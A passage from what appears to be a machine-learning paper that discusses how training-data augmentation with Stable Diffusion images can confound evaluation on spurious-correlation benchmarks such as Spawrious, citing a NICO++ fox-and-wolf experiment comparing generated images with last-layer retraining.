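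The tests on Waterbirds and MetaShift also use no generated images. A repair tested on Spawrious would be harder to interpret because Stable Diffusion v1.4 generated the test images. In O2O-Hard, the test bulldogs stand on mountains. Suppose someone used the same model to add bulldogs on mountains to the training set. If the model gives mountain bulldogs unusually thick fur, the classifier would learn to expect thick fur on them, and its score would rise even if it still failed on photographs of bulldogs on mountains.

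Using a different or differently adapted generator for the test, as Xing and colleagues did, would remove some of this advantage, but not the advantage of having seen the test combination in training. Yadav and colleagues addressed the latter in an experiment on foxes and wolves from NICO++. Their prompts covered grass, roads, rocks and water, while the test used real photographs taken in autumn or in dim light. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% with ERM to 87.4% with the generated images, but retraining only the last layer, without those images, reached 87.3%.
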